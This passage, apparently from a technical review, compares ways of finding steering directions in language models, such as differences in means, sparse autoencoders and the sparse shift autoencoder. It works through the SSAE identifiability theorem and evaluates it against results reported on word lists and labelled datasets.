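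The size of the advantage varied widely. On ImageNet photographs encoded by DINOv2, the loss was 0.0055 for clustering, 0.0096 for the TopK SAE and 0.0044 for a supervised method that used the labels. On film reviews encoded by DeBERTa, the loss was 0.6849 for clustering and 0.6858 for the TopK SAE. Guessing at random between two equally common labels gives 0.693, so neither method had found a useful direction for sentiment.

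Cornet and colleagues also ran each method with different random seeds and measured how well the concepts matched across runs. Clustering was more consistent than the TopK SAE in seven of nine comparisons. The largest gap was on the sound recordings of AudioSet, where clustering scored 0.830 and the TopK SAE scored 0.601. A plain SAE with a sparsity penalty was even more consistent in several cases, but usually had a higher loss.

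These results are surprising because random pairs differ in many ways, and each difference includes all of them. A likely explanation is that each cluster centre averages many differences, so properties unrelated to the cluster tend to cancel. But the experiment compares clusters of differences with SAEs trained on activations, so the gain could come from using differences or from clustering. The evidence about causal effects is also more limited than the evidence about labels, since it consists of selected examples, such as weakening "Romanticism" and strengthening "abstract painting" in the representation of a romantic picture of a ship.

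K-means is also limited because it assigns each difference to exactly one cluster. If an eleventh pair changed both politeness and length, its difference would be (2, 2), and k-means would need a third centre to represent it exactly. A difference SAE could add its two existing latents. Ten concepts that can each change or stay the same give 1,023 possible combinations of changes, which could require 1,023 clusters but only ten latents.

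### Encoding before subtracting

Researchers can also compare pairs using an SAE already trained on ordinary activations, by encoding both activations and subtracting the codes. This differs from encoding the difference because the encoder is not linear. For example, suppose a latent computes ReLU(z − 1), where z is a linear function of the activation, and z is 3 for one text and 0.5 for the other. The latent's codes are 2 and 0, so subtracting them gives 2, while encoding the difference gives ReLU(2.5 − 1) = 1.5.

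- Subtracting first gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the latent's value is ReLU(2.5 − 1) = 1.5.
- Encoding first gives ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and the difference is 2.

The result of subtracting first depends only on the difference between the two inputs, while the result of encoding first also depends on the starting level. The inputs 0.9 and −1.6 have the same difference as the original pair, so subtracting first again gives 1.5, but encoding first gives 0 because neither input reaches the latent's threshold. For 5 and 2.5, which also have that difference, subtracting first still gives 1.5, but encoding first gives 2.5. If the two texts in the original example are swapped, subtracting first gives 0 and encoding first gives −2.

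A difference SAE needs an encoder trained on differences. Reusing an existing SAE's encoder to avoid this training would be a mistake, because its thresholds suit whole activations, which include a static component and topic information. Differences contain little of either.

Despite the nonlinear encoder, the codes have an exact relation to the difference-in-means vector. Nguyen and colleagues derive it from the fact that each activation equals its reconstruction plus an error. Let δⱼ be the average value of latent j in the negated sentences minus its average in the affirmative ones, and let Dⱼ be its decoder direction. Subtracting and averaging the reconstructions cancels the decoder bias, which leaves

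Σ δⱼDⱼ = v − (ē₁ − ē₂).

Here v is the difference-in-means vector, and ē₁ and ē₂ are the average reconstruction errors for the negated and affirmative sentences. If these averages are equal, the SAE's latents reproduce v exactly, however large the errors are.

The errors can also contain the whole contrast. In the earlier example, suppose an SAE represents the static offset and the topic but has no latent for the target or the confound. It reconstructs both (40, 4, 3) and (40, 3, 0) as (40, 3, 0). The first error is (0, 1, 3), the second is zero, and no latent changes between the texts. The SAE would still score well on reconstruction, because the missing vector is so short compared with the activation.

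In practice, researchers keep only a few of the latents. Nguyen and colleagues ranked them by δⱼ, tried steering with each of the top ten at several promising layers, and selected the best one for each model. Few of the latents they tried had a strong effect, so a large δⱼ alone was a poor predictor of whether a latent could steer the model. In Gemma-3-4B, the selected latent is active mainly on negation words. Steering with it inserted negations in 91.0% to 97.0% of cases across the four languages, compared with 83.0% to 99.0% for difference-in-means vectors fitted separately to each language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected latent was weaker. It removed only 57.1% of negations from Vietnamese sentences, while the difference-in-means vector removed 74.5%.

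An existing SAE can also change the average instead of replacing it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, look for latents whose average values differ most between the two sets, relative to their variance within each set. They multiply those latents by a factor m between 10 and 100, decode, add the original reconstruction error back, and compute the difference in means from the altered activations. Since everything else is unchanged, the new vector is

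v + (m − 1) Σ δⱼDⱼ,

with the sum running only over the selected latents. This is the ordinary average plus a large multiple of the kind of vector that Nguyen and colleagues built from latents.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the steering success rate for all six concepts tested, by between 2 percentage points for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and 16 for political speech. But Zhao and colleagues used 50 prompts per concept, so a 2-point gain means success on only one more prompt. They also tried up to 35 combinations of m and the number of selected latents. The ordinary average has neither setting, so their method had more chances to score well by luck.

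Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, describes selecting latents by such contrasts as an extension of contrastive activation addition. Morise's own method starts from how often each latent is active in a set of texts. It predicts how a steering vector would change those frequencies, and adds latents one at a time to bring the frequencies closer to those in the target texts. In a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives, Morise's method beat that of Zhao and colleagues on six.

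### Averages against single latents

Whether a latent from an existing SAE steers better than an average difference depends heavily on the task and on how the researcher selects the latent. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two methods on prompts with and without an explicit instruction. Xie listed the latents most active at the final token of each version and discarded those on both lists. The discarded latents included one for references to programming interfaces and one for data structures. Using either one to steer towards JSON, a structured data format, brought no improvement.

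Steering Gemma-2-9B with the difference-in-means vector made it answer in JSON, without being told to, 97.56% of the time. The best single latent succeeded 43.9% of the time, less than the 67.07% that Xie got by adding the word "JSON" to the prompt. Another latent with a JSON-related label never succeeded. This may be because answering in JSON involves brackets, quotation marks and field names, and the difference-in-means vector includes all of these while each latent covers only some.

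The gap almost disappeared for answers in lower case. Steering with the average succeeded 95.56% of the time and steering with two individual latents succeeded 91.11% and 92.22% of the time, compared with 80% for a direct instruction. Neither latent's label mentioned lower case. A label may therefore fail to predict the effect of steering with a latent, whether the label sounds relevant, as with JSON, or irrelevant, as here. On mathematics problems, Xie reports that a single latent beat the average. In those tests the steering strength declined as the answer went on, because constant steering with a latent often made the model repeat words.

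The largest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the source of the discouraging SAE results mentioned earlier. Difference-in-means beat the SAE at both detecting concepts and steering, though prompting steered much better than either. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so steering with an SAE latent scores zero if it inserts the concept but makes the answer incoherent.

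*AxBench* also included the principal-component method of Zou and colleagues, which scored below difference-in-means. But the benchmark applied the method to random pairs of texts. If half the texts contain a concept, about half the random pairs will have it in both texts or in neither, so their differences won't reflect it. The differences will also include unrelated changes in topic. The low score is therefore weak evidence against taking principal components of the differences between well-matched pairs.

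Part of the SAE's poor result came from the choice of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post by subject. For every latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent was active predicted the tag, and kept the best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each latent separately, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all.

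With these changes, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the *AxBench* score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but scored below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random latents and the labels published for them, their scores were about as low as those *AxBench* had reported. But the two studies used different concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new ones, probably because simple tags such as "baseball" are easier to follow. So better selection explains some of the improvement, and easier concepts may explain the rest.

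All of these SAEs were trained on activations. A difference SAE might do better because it has fewer concepts to separate, but the comparisons provide no direct evidence for that. They do show that a difference SAE should be tested against the average of its training data, which takes almost no compute and often steers well.

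## Sparse shift autoencoders and their identifiability theorem

An average of differences mixes all the concepts that change across the pairs, and principal components separate them only if their directions are perpendicular. Joshi and colleagues proved that their difference SAE, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), can separate the concepts under four assumptions, even when no pair changes only one concept. They presented an early version at a workshop in July 2025, and the full paper followed at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The proof covers an idealised problem with unlimited pairs and no noise, and the SSAE they trained departs from it in several ways.

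### Pairs in which unknown concepts change

The theorem assumes a process that generates pairs of activations. The process draws a set S of concepts that will change, then draws two lists of concept values, c and c̃, which agree on every concept outside S. Each list produces a text, and the language model turns the two texts into activations z and z̃. The researcher sees the activations but not S, c or c̃, so nobody has to label or count the concepts that changed.

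The set of varying concepts, V, contains every concept that can change in at least one kind of pair. If some pairs change politeness and length, and others change length and language, then V contains politeness, length and language, even though no single pair changes all three. Topic is not in V if the two texts in each pair share the same topic.

Write Δz for the difference vector z̃ − z, and Δc for the list of changes in the varying concepts. Everything outside V cancels, which leaves

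Δz = BΔc.

This is the earlier cancellation without its noise terms. Each column of B is the direction of one varying concept, and n is the number of columns. Superposition makes the full matrix A impossible to invert, but B may have few enough columns to be invertible, and the theorem depends on B being invertible.

### The objective

The SSAE has n latents, one for each varying concept. Its encoder and decoder are

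f = E(Δz − b′) + b

Δẑ = Df + b′.

Training chooses the matrices and offsets to minimise the average of ‖Δz − Δẑ‖², while keeping the average number of non-zero latents per pair at or below β. In the theorem, β is the average number of concepts that actually change per pair. For example, if four pairs change one concept each and two pairs change two each, β is 8/6, or about 1.33. After training, the columns of D serve as steering vectors.

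Gradient-based training cannot use this count directly, because a small change in a latent almost never changes whether it is zero. Joshi and colleagues instead limit the sum of the latents' absolute values (the L1 norm) when they train an SSAE. The theorem applies only to the count (the L0 norm).

### Four assumptions

1. **Linearity.** The linear representation hypothesis, z = Ac, holds.
2. **Injectivity.** Different shifts Δc always give different vectors BΔc. Equivalently, no column of B is a weighted sum of the others.
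3. **Span.** The shifts that occur include n linearly independent ones, so they do not all lie in a smaller subspace.
4. **Diversity.** For every concept k in V, the sets S that leave k out must together cover all the other varying concepts: ⋃{S : k ∉ S} = V \ {k}. In addition, for each S, the sizes of the changes must follow a continuous joint distribution, one with a probability density.

Injectivity means that n cannot exceed the number of entries in the activation, since a space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 linearly independent directions. The three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier example break the assumption because they sum to zero. The assumption still allows directions to overlap heavily, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are linearly independent.

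The equation in the diversity assumption means that, for any two varying concepts, some pairs must change the first without the second, and others must change the second without the first. The changes may otherwise be statistically dependent. For example, longer texts could usually be more polite, as long as the relationship is not exact.

### Recovery up to a mixture

Proposition 1 drops the limit on non-zero latents and uses only linearity, injectivity and span. Its conclusion is that every decoder with the lowest possible error has the form

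D = BL,

where L is some invertible n × n matrix. The code is then L⁻¹Δc. The SSAE has found the right n-dimensional subspace, but each decoder direction can be a mixture of all the varying concepts.

The proof treats the encoder and decoder as matrices without offsets and takes four steps:

1. The true directions give zero error. With D = B, the encoder can be the pseudoinverse B⁺, which satisfies B⁺B = I by injectivity. Every solution must therefore also reach zero error.
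2. For any solution, this means BΔc = DEBΔc for every shift that occurs.
3. By the span assumption, n of these shifts are linearly independent. Placing them side by side gives an invertible matrix, and cancelling it from both sides leaves B = DEB.
4. EB is square, and it must be invertible, since otherwise DEB would lose information that B keeps. Setting L = (EB)⁻¹ gives D = BL.

Suppose concept 1 is politeness, with direction b₁, and concept 2 is length, with direction b₂. Proposition 1 allows a solution with decoder directions b₁ and b₁ + 2b₂. If only length changes, by 3, the code is (−1.5, 1.5), and the reconstruction is −1.5b₁ + 1.5(b₁ + 2b₂) = 3b₂, which has zero error. But increasing the second latent by 1 to steer the model raises politeness by 1 and length by 2.

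A researcher could undo the mixture by estimating L⁻¹, which requires pairs that change one known concept at a time. Joshi and colleagues note that this might take fewer such pairs than learning to steer from scratch, but it would still need the labelled data that the method is meant to avoid.

Proposition 2 adds the diversity assumption and the limit β. Each decoder direction is then a multiple of a single column of B, so only the order of the concepts and the scale and sign of each direction remain unknown. Under the linearity assumption, steering with such a direction changes only one concept.

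### Why sparsity separates the concepts

In six example pairs, politeness and length change by (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The table compares the code for the true directions with the code for the mixed solution, whose second direction changes politeness by 1 and length by 2.

| Shift | Code, true directions | Non-zero | Code, mixed directions | Non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
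| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 1 | (−1.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | | 9 |

Both solutions reconstruct all six differences perfectly. The mixed direction matches (1, 2) exactly, so the mixed solution needs one fewer coefficient there, but it needs one more for each of the two pairs where only length changes. With β = 8/6, the true directions meet the limit and the mixed ones exceed it.

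The gap grows with more data. With 200 pairs of each kind (politeness only, length only, both) and sizes drawn from a continuous distribution, the true directions need 200 + 200 + 400 = 800 coefficients. A mixed direction can match one of the joint changes exactly, but the probability that a second has the same ratio of politeness to length is zero. The mixed solution therefore needs at least 200 + 400 + 399 = 999 coefficients.

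The saving grows if joint changes occur in the same proportion. With the shifts (2, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the true directions need 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 coefficients. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) need only 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5, because (1, 1) alone covers both joint changes. Setting β to the true average of 1.5 coefficients per shift does not rule out the wrong directions, since both solutions meet this limit with zero error. The continuity condition excludes such data.

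One of Joshi and colleagues' word lists comes close to this case. It has equal numbers of pairs that change gender, language, or both. Their printed examples include four pairs that change both: "Duc" and "Duchess", "Widow" and "Veuf", "Taureau" and "Cow", and "Hen" and "Coq". In all four, the feminine word is English and the masculine word is French. If gender and language each added a fixed vector, these four differences would lie along a single line. Three pairs, one changing gender, one changing language and one changing both, would then need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 coefficients with the true directions. They would also need 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 with one direction for gender and another for "feminine and English", so counting coefficients would not distinguish the two sets of directions. Real activations are less regular, and the rest of the list may include other combinations, but the design of a list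 of two-valued concepts does not provide continuous changes.

### The general argument

The sparsity argument comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which studies a model that learns many prediction tasks at once. Each task depends on a few hidden features, and the paper proves that requiring the sparsest possible predictors recovers those features. Joshi and colleagues replace a task's weights with the concept shift of a pair. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had already reused the argument in *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, for data in which each observation reveals only some of the hidden variables.

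Say that a latent responds to a concept if its row of L⁻¹ has a non-zero entry for that concept. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The true directions give zero error and use exactly β non-zero latents on average. Every solution must therefore have zero error too, so Proposition 1 applies.
2. A latent is zero when none of the concepts it responds to change. When at least one of them changes, the latent is non-zero, because continuously varying changes cancel exactly with probability zero.
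3. L⁻¹ is invertible, so it is possible to match every latent with a different concept to which it responds. Each latent is then active at least as often as its matched concept changes.
4. Adding this up over the latents gives an average of at least β active latents. The limit allows no more than β, so each latent is active exactly when its matched concept changes.
5. Suppose the latent matched with politeness also responded to length. By the diversity assumption, some pairs change length but not politeness. The latent would be active in those pairs, which contradicts step 4.

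So each latent responds to one concept, and each decoder direction is a multiple of one column of B.

The proof leaves out the offsets, which is probably harmless under these assumptions because the probability that a fixed offset exactly cancels a continuously varying change is zero. But if a concept always changes by the same amount, the decoder bias can absorb that change, as in the earlier example with politeness and length.

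The continuity assumption is also stronger than necessary. Lachapelle and colleagues require only that, for each S, no fixed weighted sum of the changes is zero with positive probability. A bell-shaped distribution spread over all directions satisfies this, and so does a uniform distribution on a sphere, which has no density. A distribution confined to a line in the plane fails, as does one with finitely many possible values.

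### Which sets of changes are diverse enough

The condition on sets can hold even when every pair changes more than one concept. Suppose three concepts vary and the possible sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The condition holds because, for each concept, one set omits it and contains the other two. The set {2, 3} omits concept 1, {1, 3} omits concept 2, and {1, 2} omits concept 3.

It fails for the sets {1, 2} and {3}. Only {3} leaves out concept 1, and it also leaves out concept 2, so no pair changes one of these concepts without the other. The first four steps of the argument still apply, so one latent responds to concept 3 alone, but the other two may each respond to both 1 and 2. For example, one could represent the sum of the two changes and the other their difference. This does not increase the number of latents used per pair, because each pair of type {1, 2} still needs two.

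*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) developed a theory of such cases for hidden factors that influence one another over time. The theory specifies which factors will remain mixed, given the pattern of influences. Lachapelle and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for tasks, and argued that the full condition usually holds when the number of different sets is very large.

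Contrastive datasets often break the condition in another way, because the target changes in every pair. Suppose politeness always changes and length changes in half the pairs, so the sets are {1} and {1, 2}, and both include politeness. The true directions b₁ and b₂ need one latent for the first kind of pair and two for the second, and so do the directions b₁ and b₁ + b₂. This second solution recovers the target's direction b₁ correctly. Its other latent has a value exactly equal to the change in length, but that latent's decoder direction also contains politeness. A researcher could therefore check the length latent against labelled texts, find a perfect match, and still change politeness when steering with it. Adding some pairs in which only length changes would fix this.

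### Conditions on the pairs or on the directions

There is another route to identifiability, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, followed for SAEs trained on ordinary activations. They require the decoder directions that appear in any two observed codes to be nearly perpendicular as a group. More precisely, for any code f that uses only those directions,

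(1 − ε)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖f‖²

for some small ε. Researchers can measure this on a trained SAE. Nelson and colleagues also need varied combinations of latents, so no two latents may always be active together.

They proved that, for some dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Two training runs could then learn the same decoder directions but assign different concepts to the same text. This cannot happen in an SSAE whose decoder is injective, because the decoder's columns are then linearly independent and each difference has only one exact code.

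Joshi and colleagues argue that conditions like near-perpendicularity suit language models badly because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are often correlated. But correlation alone does not violate such a condition, since two concepts can often occur together and still have perpendicular directions. The SSAE's assumptions have the advantage of allowing directions to overlap, but they require that few concepts vary and that the changes be diverse.

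### How many concepts may vary

The limit on n applies to the total number of distinct concepts that change across all pairs, not the number that change in a typical pair. A dataset in which only five concepts change in each pair can still violate the injectivity assumption if different concepts change in different pairs.

This matters most for the random pairs that Joshi and colleagues allow and the post-reply pairs they suggest. For general text, V would contain nearly every concept that varies between texts, and under superposition these concepts outnumber the dimensions. B would then have the same problem as A, so the theorem would not apply, although the SSAE might still find useful directions.

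Injectivity can fail even when V is small. One of Joshi and colleagues' datasets consists of phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", with ten possible values each for colour, shape and object. They treat every contrast between two values of an attribute as a concept, which gives 45 concepts per attribute and 135 in total, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. But if each colour adds a fixed vector, the change from red to green equals the change from red to blue plus the change from blue to green. The 45 colour contrasts then span at most nine dimensions, and all 135 contrasts span at most 27. Injectivity therefore fails, and the theorem does not cover this dataset when its concepts are defined this way.

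Even where the theorem holds, mistakes are also harder to detect when pairs change many concepts. Suppose 100 concepts vary and each pair changes all but one, chosen at random. This satisfies the diversity condition on sets, and the true directions need 99 non-zero latents per pair. If one latent wrongly responds to a second concept, it becomes active in the 1% of pairs where it should be zero, raising the average number of non-zero latents to 99.01. Ruling out this mistake requires a limit on that average accurate to about one part in 10,000. If each pair changed only one concept, the same mistake would raise the average from 1 to 1.01, a 1% increase that is much easier to detect.

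### Choosing the number of latents and the limit

The theorem assumes that the SSAE has exactly n latents and that β equals the true average number of changes, but nobody knows either number for real text.

With too few latents, the SSAE cannot reconstruct every difference. With too many, the sparsest solution probably leaves the extra latents at zero in every pair, by the counting argument. Their decoder directions could then be anything, and a researcher could discard them. Under the L1 limit, however, two latents with the same direction can also share one concept without increasing the L1 norm, since |a/2| + |a/2| = |a|. Joshi and colleagues found that extra latents made training less consistent. On four word lists, the mean correlation coefficient, which here measures how well the latents of separately trained SSAEs match, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76.

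Setting β too high or too low can lead the SSAE to learn the wrong directions. In the six-pair example, a limit of 1.5 instead of 1.33 would admit the mixed solution, and the objective would not favour the true solution because both have zero error. With a limit of 1, the true directions could not reconstruct all the pairs that change both concepts. Some error would be unavoidable, and the directions with the smallest error need not be the true ones.

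Joshi and colleagues choose β by how closely repeated training runs agree. For each value of β, they train the SSAE from five random starting points, compare all ten pairs of runs, and use the median match as the score. Reconstruction error would be a poor criterion, as the mixed solutions above show.

Consistency between runs is necessary for identifiability but does not show that the learned directions are correct. Nelson and colleagues make the same distinction. Researchers can measure agreement between runs without access to the true concepts, but they need that access to evaluate whether the concepts were recovered. If the objective favours a particular mixture of concepts, separate runs may all converge on it and agree perfectly.

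### Absolute values in place of a count

The L1 limit can favour a mixture even when all four assumptions hold. Suppose politeness and length have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the data include the shifts (3, 2), (2, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 1), drawn from a continuous distribution. The L1 norms of these shifts sum to 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 when measured in the true directions. They sum to only 4.24 + 4.24 + 1.41 + 1.41 = 11.3 when measured in two mixed directions, also of length 1, that point along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

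Counting non-zero coefficients reverses the ranking, with 6 for the true directions and 8 for the mixed ones. The direction (1, 1) nearly matches the two large joint changes, which lowers the L1 norm but not the count. L1 is most likely to favor mixed directions when many pairs change several concepts by similar amounts, and the SSAE would be most useful for those pairs.

The L1 norm also depends on scale, so an SSAE could meet any limit on it by shrinking its latents and lengthening its decoder directions. Lachapelle and colleagues note this problem in their own method. Joshi and colleagues prevent it by rescaling each column of D to length 1 after every training step.

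Joshi and colleagues limit the average absolute value per latent, so β is no longer a number of concepts. They set it to 0.1 for pairs that change only language and 0.2 for pairs that change gender, language or both. They list being able to set the limit using domain knowledge as an advantage over a sparsity penalty. But knowing that about two concepts change per pair would not be enough to choose an L1 limit, because the typical size of a change also matters.

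One clear advantage of L1 is that it tolerates noise. The encoder has no threshold, so the slightest noise makes nearly every latent non-zero in every pair, whatever the decoder directions are. An exact limit on the number of non-zero latents would therefore be useless for real activations with this encoder. For example, if noise turns the code (2, 0) into (2.01, 0.03), the number of non-zero latents doubles from 1 to 2, while the L1 norm only rises from 2 to 2.04.

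Two normalisation steps also depart from the theory. Joshi and colleagues normalise the SSAE's input so that each difference vector has the same overall size. This should do little harm, because dividing a shift by a positive number does not change which concepts changed or in what proportion. They also describe a layer normalisation after the encoder, which their encoder equations omit. In its basic form, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a code's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It would turn (2, 0, 0) into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), which has no zeros, and the encoder would no longer be affine.

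Finally, the propositions describe the best possible solution with unlimited data. They do not guarantee that training will find it or specify how many pairs that would take. Joshi and colleagues' word lists contain roughly 100 to 200 pairs, while each encoder row for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights to fit.

### What the recovered directions leave open

Even a perfect SSAE doesn't label the concept that each direction represents. To identify the concept, Joshi and colleagues propose adding different multiples of the direction to an activation and reading the text the model generates. The text also shows the direction's sign. The scale remains arbitrary, so a coefficient of 2 has no meaning until someone calibrates it.

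The recovered directions also need not match everyday concepts. Under the theorem, the method recovers the coordinates in which the changes are sparsest, and the assumptions define those as the true concepts. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a model might represent one human concept, such as truthfulness, as two separate ones. Two concepts can also look like one if they always change in the same proportion, which breaks the span assumption. So the choice of pairs partly determines what counts as one concept.

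The guarantee also covers only differences built from the concepts that vary across the training pairs. It doesn't constrain the encoder's output for a difference that involves anything else. For example, an SSAE trained on changes in gender and language could return a large value for "gender" on a pair that differs only in tense.

The proof uses only the map from concepts to activations, not the layers that follow. It therefore doesn't establish whether the model uses a recovered direction, and steering can only partly test this.

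## Tests of shift autoencoders on text with known concepts

The identifiability theorem assumes unlimited pairs without noise, so it doesn't show how well an SSAE works on a few hundred real ones. To test this, researchers need texts with known concepts, so that they can compare the latents with labels. Joshi and colleagues ran such tests on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, two open models whose activations have 2,304 and 512 entries. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SSAEs with other SAEs on a much larger set of generated sentences and measured the side effects of steering with each latent. The two studies are not fully independent, since Joshi and Sridhar worked on both.

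### The mean correlation coefficient

Both studies score recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Joshi and colleagues compute the absolute correlation between every latent and every concept label. They then match each concept with a different latent, choosing the matches that maximize the sum of the correlations, and average the matched correlations. A score of 1 means that every concept has a latent that tracks it perfectly, apart from scale and sign.

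Suppose concept 1 has correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 with latents 1 and 2, and concept 2 has correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 with the same latents. Both concepts correlate best with latent 1, but the MCC matches each latent to at most one concept. Matching latent 1 to concept 2 gives a total of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and matching it to concept 1 gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The MCC uses the larger total, so it is 1.4/2 = 0.7. Mueller and colleagues let concepts share a latent, which would raise the score to (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

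An MCC between training runs, by contrast, measures only how consistent the runs are with each other. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls this statistical identifiability and uses structural identifiability for agreement with the true factors.

Joshi and colleagues first tested the SSAE on artificial data that satisfied the theorem's assumptions. They drew concept changes from a uniform distribution and multiplied them by a dense matrix to get difference vectors. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed in each pair, the SSAE had an MCC of 0.993, compared with 0.769 for an affine baseline. The SSAE recovered the concepts here even though it was trained with a limit on the L1 norm of the latents instead of the number of non-zero latents.

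### Word lists and labelled texts

Joshi and colleagues ran the language model tests on four lists of word pairs and four existing datasets. The pairs in the first list change only language (English to French), and those in the second change only gender. The third list changes gender, language or both. In the fourth, which they call correlated, some pairs change English to French and others English to German. The existing datasets cover truthful answers (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and the gender of people described in short biographies (Bias in Bios).

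They compared the SSAE with Gemma Scope and with three kinds of SAE that they trained themselves. They also included a linear probe, a classifier trained with the concept labels. The MCCs on Gemma-2-2B were:

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Best other SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
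| Correlated | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE scored highest among the unsupervised methods on all eight datasets, but its lead was large only on the correlated list. On refusal, its lead of 0.01 was much smaller than its standard deviation of 0.04. Its lead on Bias in Bios is also unreliable, because the standard deviation there was 0.21.

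The SSAE's main success also came on the correlated list, which does not test its claimed advantage of learning from pairs in which several concepts change at once. Each pair in that list changes English to French or English to German, never both, so only one concept changes. Among the word lists, only the one with gender and language tests whether the SSAE can separate concepts that change together, and there it led Gemma Scope by 0.05.

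The SSAE's large lead did not carry over to Pythia-70M. On the correlated list, it scored 0.71 and a public SAE for that model scored 0.70. The SAEs that Joshi and colleagues trained themselves scored only 0.52 to 0.55. On sycophancy, the SSAE scored lowest of any method, at 0.43, compared with 0.49 for the public SAE and 0.98 for the probe.

Surprisingly, the SSAE beat the probe on all four word lists in both models, even though the probe had the labels during training. The MCC may favor the SSAE because it uses the labels to pick the best of thousands of latents, while the probe has one output per concept. The probe may also overfit with only 100 to 200 examples. The probe did much better on sycophancy, refusal and the biographies, so the final-layer activations contained the information, but no single SSAE latent captured it well.

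The baseline SAEs encode activations instead of differences, and they also have a ReLU or a similar function that the SSAE lacks. Without an ordinary SAE trained on the same differences, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from subtraction. The comparison also omits the difference-in-means vector, the obvious baseline for datasets where only one concept varies.

### Similarity to held-out differences

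To measure steering accuracy, Joshi and colleagues held out pairs that differ in one concept. They took the decoder direction for that concept and computed its cosine similarity with each held-out difference vector. The SSAE usually scored highest, and its advantage was clearest on the correlated list and the list with gender and language.

This score favours a method trained on differences, because held-out pairs from the same list have the same confounds as the training pairs. Suppose every difference contains the target concept plus a confound of equal length in a perpendicular direction. The target's true direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the differences, while the combined direction of target and confound has a similarity of 1. An SAE trained on whole activations might find the true direction and score lower than an SSAE that found the combined one.

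A short calculation shows what the score measures. For a unit vector u and differences dᵢ, the average cosine similarity is

(1/N) Σ u · dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ = u · [(1/N) Σ dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖].

The u with the highest possible score points along the average of the differences after scaling each to length 1. So on test pairs that change one concept, no method can score higher than this average, and a high score means that a decoder direction lies close to it. A high score is evidence that the direction will reproduce a typical difference, which is useful for steering, but it is not evidence that the direction contains only the concept.

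Joshi and colleagues also describe the score as the similarity between steered and target activations. That version would be less informative, because activations that share a large offset are very similar even before steering. In the earlier example, (40, 4, 3) and (40, 3, 0) had a cosine similarity of 0.997 before steering.

A transfer test rules out some of the confounds. Joshi and colleagues learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations and compared it with the English-French differences for household objects. The SSAE's direction transferred well, while those of the ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. A confound specific to occupations, such as the endings of job titles, could not explain this. But both lists pair single English words with their French translations, so anything else that usually differs between the two languages' words, such as how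 rare they are in the model's training text, could also transfer.

Joshi and colleagues also trained SSAEs at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity to the target was highest at the last layer and nearly as high around layers 13 to 15. The middle layers matter for steering because a vector added there can still influence the model's later computation.

### More latents than concepts

The SSAEs in the main tests had as many latents as the activation has entries, far more than the number of labelled concepts. Joshi and colleagues separately compared larger and smaller SSAEs. Extra latents lowered the MCC on TruthfulQA from 0.93 to 0.69, and also lowered it on the word lists. But the larger SSAEs' steering vectors were more similar to the target differences on every dataset.

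The MCCs from this comparison differ from those in the main results. On the language list, for instance, the larger SSAEs scored 0.76 in this comparison and 0.91 in the main results. The lower score appears to measure agreement between training runs and the higher one agreement with labels, which would explain the difference.

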